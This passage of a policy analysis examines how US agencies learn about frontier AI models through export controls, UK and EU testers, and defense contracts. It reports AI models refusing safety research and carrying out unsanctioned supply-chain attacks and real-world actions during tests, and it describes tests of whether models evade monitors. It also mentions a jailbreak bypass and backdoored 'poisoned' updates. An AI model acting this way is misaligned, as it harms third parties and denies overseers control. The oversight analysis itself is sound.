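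### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration's case starts with the model's capability. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level had to go through the administration until the government had hardened its own defenses. On this view, safeguards that are adequate for an ordinary model are inadequate for one that can attack networks better than almost any human. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after he refused.

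Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The company was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the access without needing a threat.

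Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass was narrow and let the model find only minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same tasks. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and all eight of the other models tested could do that too, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled any model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases.

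Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a statutory process with clear technical grounds, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes a test of incremental risk (whether a model gives an adversary anything new) from a test of capability (only whether the model has a dangerous ability). Anthropic's experiments are strong evidence on the first question but less useful on the second, because they show what one technique had revealed by mid-June, not what a patient attacker might eventually get out of the model. The NSA's finding was broader, but nobody has published the evidence for it.

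The accounts of the phone calls can't be reconciled. Officials say Anthropic brushed them off, while Anthropic says they made a demand without details and set a deadline of an hour and a half. The fix took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic now also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

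### What officials already knew

By 9 June the government and Anthropic had been discussing the new executive order for weeks. Anthropic says it worked with agencies, including Commerce, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director's office, for ten weeks up to the end of June. Officials knew the release date, that the model was very good at hacking and that its safeguards were imperfect, since the company had said so at launch. They do not seem to have known about the particular gap in the safeguards that Amazon found.

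A reporting duty like the one that ended in January 2025 would not have revealed that gap either, because a developer can report only the flaws it has found. More testing time might have revealed it. The episode is better evidence for giving testers longer access and making it easy for outsiders to report flaws than for asking companies more questions about training.

Officials also lacked an agreed way to decide whether a flaw was serious. Hoefer points out that no published standard links CAISI's findings to any restriction. When a House member asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI and denied that the decision rested on a phone call. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view on 12 June, its parent department overrode it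 or relied on the NSA instead. That same week, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and it has released no account of its own.

Testing Mythos could not have revealed the Chinese-linked access, because tests don't show who else is using a model. Semafor could not establish how the White House found out (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

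### What a license application would have added

An application for an ordinary export license identifies the item, the recipient and the intended use. For a foreign employee, it also covers the person's background and the technology the person would see. BIS would then have sent the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, so several agencies would have received a written description of the model and a list of the people who wanted it. Applicants don't normally have to report training computation, training data or the model's use inside the company, though reviewers can ask for more information before they approve anything.

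The licensing system was unworkable for a consumer product. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could file or review an application for each foreign user. The license requirement acted as a ban until the parties negotiated an end to it, and news reports mention no license application.

Officials probably learned more from the negotiation than they would have from the paperwork. After the release, Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington, the two sides met almost daily, and CAISI examined the old and new safeguards side by side.

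### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", and to report any malicious activity (Reuters, quoted in Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). He kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

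Anthropic's own list, published the same day, is more specific. Designated agencies will get early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and can test both before broad release. The company will also report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

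Much of this extends work that Anthropic was already doing with CAISI, but the penalty is new. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, Commerce could cut off its foreign customers overnight. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat is worse for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. When asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

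As reported, neither list requires Anthropic to disclose a training run, describe how it protects its weights or give notice when its own staff start using a new model. The phrase "future models" could be read that broadly, but it appears beside "releases", and Anthropic's promise of early access is also tied to release.

### Could the same power reach a model in training?

Lutnick's letter named two finished models, but the rule on deemed exports does not depend on whether a model is finished or on sale. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights of a checkpoint in San Francisco, BIS could treat that as an export to India. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law and notes that if a model's weights never leave the company, a control on them would apply only to the company's foreign staff. Mayer Brown says that on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees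 who develop or maintain AI systems could need licenses wherever they work.

The government might therefore have a stronger legal position on an unreleased model than it had on Fable 5, whose customers never had access to the weights. Export rules also exempt widely distributed software. That exemption gave Anthropic a possible defense for a public product, but it would not cover a secret checkpoint.

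BIS could write to a developer requiring a license before any foreign national accessed the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If 200 foreign researchers worked on the project, the company would have to file up to 200 applications or take those researchers off it. BIS would learn from each application that the model existed and who handled its weights, months before any test under the June executive order. But BIS would first have to justify its fear that foreign military intelligence might get the model, which is harder when nobody has yet measured what the model can do.

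Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, drive away the foreign talent that American AI companies depend on. Commerce seems to have recognized this, because Lutnick's partial relief of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement. A developer could also avoid having to apply for a license by keeping foreign staff away from the weights, and BIS would then learn nothing about the training run.

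## Reliance on the UK AI Security Institute and other foreign testers

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were among the outsiders who attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. It has far more money than CAISI and publishes far more, so it has produced the best public test results of any government on American models since CAISI stopped reporting. In September 2026 the White House interrupted the arrangement for several weeks. The European Union has a legal right to notice of large training runs, which the British don't get.

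### A bigger budget and no legal powers

Britain founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's, based on Associated Press figures. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* counted more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and there were more than 100 the following year. According to the website AI Tech Connect, the institute's main testing machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,400 Nvidia chips and cost the British government £225 million, about 30 times CAISI's annual budget.

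No British law requires an American company to hand over a model, and UK AISI cannot delay a release. It works through voluntary agreements, including one with Google DeepMind that it expanded in December 2025 and one with Microsoft that it announced on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own. It also has long-running collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI.

UK AISI's access can still be deep. OpenAI describes tests in which UK AISI ran its models with internet access and without the classifiers that block hacking, to measure what the models could do for a real attacker. UK AISI has also attacked the systems companies use to monitor models internally, to see whether a misbehaving model could evade them. This gives British officials some view of internal use, the area American officials see least.

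### What the British tests found

The two joint tests of 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were the high point of formal US-UK cooperation. American officials took part and had the results before the models were released. UK AISI published its reports later, four weeks after release for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after release for o1.

A year later, UK AISI obtained a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and tested whether it would sabotage AI research it was asked to do, a risk CAISI's 2025 mission leaves out. The testers ran the snapshot and three released models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, through 270 scenarios in a simulated AI company. Another Claude model simulated the company's computer systems, using eight real research codebases rewritten to look like Anthropic's own projects. The testers found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the snapshot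 often refused to do safety research.

The most informative hacking results of 2026 are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not make generally available. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up over earlier models. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers allowed 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

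Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint of the same model. UK AISI reports that it took over the network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier checkpoint, and finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally able models would show a gap as wide as three against six by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real gain, because no model had finished that simulation before. Testing only the earlier checkpoint would have missed this gain. A government can follow a model as it changes if the company keeps sending new checkpoints.

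The institute tested GPT-5.5 more broadly, using 95 separate hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty as well as the simulated networks. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" three times in ten, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. In the June dispute, an administration official justified the restrictions on Anthropic partly by claiming that no other company's models had reached Mythos's level. On this one exercise, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first score weeks earlier, though the newer Mythos checkpoint then scored higher.

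OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true, since the two exercises measure different behavior, but an official with only the system card would have seen only the more reassuring result.

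Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, during 122 test runs with internet access, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. UK AISI itself disclosed these actions in its *Incident Report*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester, a private firm, disclosed similar incidents the same day. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since the incidents and the work that remained.

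### How the findings reach Washington

The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange research, share access to models and lend each other staff. Six months later UK AISI wrote that it had "begun to operationalise joint testing", but the public record shows less cooperation than the agreement promised. Neither government appears to have announced an end to the agreement, although both institutes have since changed their names and the US government has changed its AI policy.

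| Channel | What the governments promise | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK agreement | Joint tests, shared research, shared model access, staff exchanges | Two joint tests of unreleased US models, both in 2024; one joint test of a Chinese model in July 2026 |
| Private briefings | Findings inform work with "national security partners and international counterparts" | No account of what US agencies received, or when |
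| Published reports | No fixed schedule | Frequent in 2026, usually after the developer has announced the model |
| International network of institutes | Common methods for testing AI | Meetings and shared exercises; no published result on an unreleased US model |

The phrase about partners and counterparts comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It makes regular briefings plausible, and two close intelligence allies would probably discuss a model that could take over a company network. But the phrase sets no deadline for the UK to share information.

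The clause on sharing access to models could be the most valuable part of the 2024 agreement, because it might let American testers work on a model that only British testers had, or the reverse. The company that owns the model would presumably have to agree. There is no public example of such sharing. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that the two staffs still cooperate well, but that model was public, so neither side needed the other's access.

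The other foreign institutes matter less here because their cooperation helps American officials test better but doesn't tell them which models are coming. Britain has agreements with counterparts in Australia, Canada, France and Germany, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on testing practice. In a 2025 exercise, members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

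An American agency can learn of a dangerous ability through UK AISI only if the developer gives UK AISI the model, the testers find the problem, and the British government passes it on before release. The US government cannot ensure that any of these steps happens, but it can stop the developer from sharing the model.

### The September 2026 request

Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, an update to its restricted hacking model, from the UK AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of US organizations and promised to work with the government on widening access.

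On 24 September Politico reported that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office led by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

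*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. British testers could use the models like any other customer once they were on sale. But they lost the chance to test them in the weeks before launch, when a developer can still change a model, and probably also the chance to test versions with safeguards off.

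The administration cited security, saying it wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before the models went to partners. The senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account in June, when British and American testers had both worked on Fable 5 before its launch. The Americans may have gone first then, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

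The case for a first look is reasonable. A flaw that a new model finds in an American power company's software is easier to fix before many people know about it, and each extra tester is another place a model or its results could leak from. The July incident may also have made officials nervous about British test security, though none has cited it on the record.

The head start gained by keeping a close ally waiting for a few weeks adds little to the time defenders already have. In July, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so defenders have some months before criminals can download a comparable model. Leaks from the developers would be more serious. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told the *Guardian* in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile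 country from stealing their models.

The request meant losing a second opinion. If the American review takes the full 30 days of the June framework and the company launches as soon as it ends, British testers get no time with the model before release. Washington would then have to depend on its own, less well-funded testers, and no outsider would see their results. A request like this makes the government's knowledge more exclusive but probably less complete, since two teams using different exercises catch more problems than one.

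The companies were formally free to refuse, but Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the license requirement on Anthropic's models, and a letter like the one in June would cover British testers along with all other foreigners. Anthropic seems to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the report that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes. When Reuters covered the story, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had responded. The only evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's reporting,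 though that reporting fits the British government's interest in publicizing the news. UK AISI's posts up to 26 October include no test of Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September, but a test can take weeks to write up.

British ministers did not soften their position in return. Narayan was due to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and planned to require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. The White House has published no rule on sharing models with foreign governments. The August framework may already restrict such sharing, though Conner still considered this an open question two days after the reversal. If it does, officials could end British access again without an announcement.

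### What Brussels can require

The European Union is in a stronger position than Britain because it has a statute, the AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

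The words "will be met" in Article 52 matter most because they make the duty apply from the planning stage. The Act's preamble explains that developers must set aside chips in advance, so they know roughly how large a run will be. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accordingly tells developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts.

The company in the earlier example decides on 20 April to start a large run on 1 June. If it has settled the size of the run by 20 April, its notice to Brussels is due by 4 May, four weeks before training begins. Under the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly rule, the first notice would have come on 15 July, after the run had passed 10^26 operations. The European threshold is also ten times lower, so it should cover many of the 2026 models that fell below the old American one.

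The notice can be short, since it need only show that the model meets the condition. The Act also makes developers keep more detailed documentation, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 provides a standard form for it. The form covers training computation, training time, energy use and data sources, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also give the office their risk assessments and an account of how they protect the weights. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to notify the Commission and keep the documentation, because those duties come from the Act.

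If developers are obeying the EU AI Act, the European Commission holds facts about the size of American training runs that no current federal rule requires developers to give the US government. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to learn which models are on it, but not any trade secrets or confidential business information that developers supply. The duty to notify the Commission may not cover some unreleased models, because it depends on putting a model on the European market, and the Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A developer that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission, but one that had planned a release would probably have sent the notice before changing its mind.

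Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may exchange such information with regulators in other countries, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The United States appears to have no such arrangement covering these notices, and it isn't obvious who would sign one, since the country has no regulator for frontier models. CAISI would be an awkward partner because it has been instructed to oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

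Developers are free to give US officials copies of what they send to Brussels. Doing so would take little extra work, which weakens the objection that a new federal reporting requirement would burden them, at least for information both governments would want. There is no public evidence that any US agency has asked for the copies.

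## Defense and civilian contracts as a source of information

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but its agencies are customers of the companies that build frontier models. They can set conditions before they pay, such as being allowed to inspect the seller's security, run their own tests and keep a copy of the model. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Details of the relationship are unusually public because it broke down in February 2026 and both sides had to explain their actions in court.

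According to the court papers, officials had close access to the models they bought. There is little sign that they learned anything through the contracts about models still in training.

### Getting a model onto a military network

The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services. A month later the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into use across the department. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District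 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

The clearance and the cloud approval concern the company and its services, not any particular model. An investigator who spends 18 months examining a company presumably learns a good deal about its owners, managers and security, and some of that would be relevant to how well it protects its model weights.

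Whenever Anthropic supplies a new Claude model for military use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it before anyone can use it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only answers the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This account comes from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut it.

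After approval, Anthropic cannot alter the model, switch it off or read military users' prompts. To update the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests again. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government may therefore know more than Anthropic about how Claude behaves in intelligence work.

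The Pentagon got Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and some defense contractors built Claude into their own products. In these cases the government's contract may be with the cloud company or the contractor, so a promise in it to report problems might not bind the developer that trained the model.

### The delivered model and the next one

The table compares what the Pentagon could learn about a Claude model on its own network with what it could learn about the next model while Anthropic was training it.

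| Question | Model on the Pentagon's network | Next model, still in training |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it do military tasks? | The Pentagon tests it before approving it | Nobody can test it until it works |
| What does it refuse to do? | Users find out every day | Depends on training still to come |
| Who can change it? | Nobody, short of delivering a new model | Anthropic's researchers |
| Who holds the weights? | The government or its cloud provider has a copy, and Anthropic keeps the original | Anthropic |
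| How much computation and what data went into it? | No public contract term | No public contract term |

Officials probably learn some things about the next model informally. The July 2025 agreement paid Anthropic to integrate its AI into the department's work, and integration work usually puts a vendor's engineers in regular contact with the customer's staff. An engineer might mention that a stronger model is due in the autumn but has no duty to, and the official who hears it may have no reason to tell CAISI or the White House.

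The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets the Pentagon audit Anthropic or requires Anthropic to report security incidents. Even a strong audit clause normally covers only the work done under the contract. If that work is running a finished model on a government network, the clause would not cover the cluster where the company is training the model's successor.

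Government customers have not always had early access to models. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told security agencies to speed up their buying so that their staff would no longer lag behind the public. This suggests that some officials were using older models than those available to paying subscribers.

### What National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 requires

President Trump signed that memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order on early access to frontier models. It replaced an earlier memorandum, number 25, and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. Its main purpose is to get the best commercial AI from several vendors into use quickly.

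The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also in effect creates a narrow duty to disclose. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that users depend on for their missions. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become requirements in government contracts.

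Suppose a vendor retrains a model in August to refuse fewer requests and wants to install the new version on a military network in September. Under a clause that followed the memorandum, the vendor would have to tell the agency about the change and wait for approval before installing it. But it could retrain the model without telling anyone, because the system in use would not yet have changed.

Agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore stop buying from a company but keep testing its models.

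Only one provision applies to models before they are delivered. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the companies' most advanced AI. The work may include helping to vet a company's staff, working with the company to attack its models and find weaknesses, and improving security at data centers. An agency that did all this would learn who has access to the weights and how well the company protects them. Commerce also asked about both in its mandatory survey, but companies can decline to take part in these partnerships.

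By the same date, the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI. The White House would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so they may remain classified. The memorandum also called for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September. The new policy must include reporting requirements, though these seem meant for agencies that use AI rather than companies that make it.

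### Civilian agencies

In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to the executive, legislative and judicial branches. A civilian agency that uses a model as an online service learns about it through ordinary use, and will usually learn less than the Pentagon, which evaluates each new version itself.

In 2025, for example, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service to suit the agency's work. A CAISI tester working with the safeguards switched off would not have encountered these refusals. They were useful to know about, but they concerned a product already on sale.

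Agencies also decide which models their staff may use. On 28 February 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model because the president had banned it the day before. Outside national security, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 sets rules for how agencies govern AI. The June memorandum asks the security agencies to stay close to those rules where they can.

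### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

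On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In emails that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended Anthropic's two limits on technical grounds, writing that they "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. He was giving the department information about where the product was unreliable, which a buyer should want.

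Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He also said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to him about new contract language.

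### Two laws and two courts

The law Hegseth first cited defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or secretly build something harmful into it. Congress passed the law with foreign suppliers in mind, but Anthropic was an American company with a Top Secret clearance. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
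|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 power to exclude risky suppliers from national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the ban | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most of its claims | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Later step | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold while the Washington court decided | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

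Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that orders by eight civilian agencies to stop using Claude were unlawful. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority took the opposite view of much the same events. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges accepted that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions on regulation. They also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic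 resolved Claude's refusals there.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defense work. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes a split over the blacklist in early September between the Pentagon and the commerce secretary, whose department had by then lifted its own export order against Anthropic.

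The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take it, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A fear about the next model

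The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In March Michael claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not do either, and a week later Michael dropped the claim. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, a new version with hidden behavior trained into it.

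The concern about hidden behavior applies to a model in training. It is reasonable in principle, because a model can behave normally in every test until a particular phrase or situation triggers the behavior, so testing the delivered version might miss it. A customer who took the risk seriously would want to know how the vendor trains the model, including who chooses the data, who can change the weights and what the vendor's own tests found. The Commerce Department's former reporting requirement covered part of this information.

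Judge Lin found nothing in the record about what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered, or why its own tests of each new model would not be enough. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon asked to see the training process. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If being a black box is a reason to exclude Anthropic, it applies equally to the vendors that replaced it, and excluding Anthropic gives the Pentagon no more information about how those vendors train their models.

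The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave a different reason for singling out Anthropic, citing trust and a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### What officials could no longer see

On 5 March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. With no new Claude models to approve for its networks, the department had no reason to run its pre-approval tests, and its staff would stop learning how the model behaved by using it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

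The loss of work with the nuclear weapons agency may have been more serious. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. The public account does not describe the projects, but few people outside the agency and its laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, so the paused work is hard to replace elsewhere. Energy was one of the eight agencies whose orders Judge Lin later found unlawful.

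Civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days. The GSA removed Claude from USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security ended or blocked its use.

Yet officials kept learning about Mythos, Anthropic's most important unreleased model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving the model to anyone outside the company, and it later let government partners use it. By mid-April, according to news reports, the NSA and NASA were deploying Mythos and OMB was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, seven weeks after the president called his company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic, which is separate from any purchase, was still in place in May.

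When the contracts broke down, the Pentagon lost much of its knowledge of models it already had. The government's early knowledge of Mythos came from briefings that Anthropic gave voluntarily. Anthropic had strong reasons to give them, since it wanted the government's goodwill during a lawsuit and wanted agencies to fix their networks before criminals had similar tools. A company with a less alarming model, or no lawsuit, might not have briefed the government.

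### Whether the threat of exclusion makes companies talk

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, not over withheld information, and there is no public case of the government dropping an AI vendor for withholding information. Still, the episode is the best available evidence of how much pressure exclusion from government contracts creates.

Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100% of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in doubt or alarm. Anthropic still refused, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The June export order got more from Anthropic in less time. Within 18 days, the company had promised reports of misuse and early access to future models. Those promises may also have been easier to make because they crossed neither of its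 two limits.

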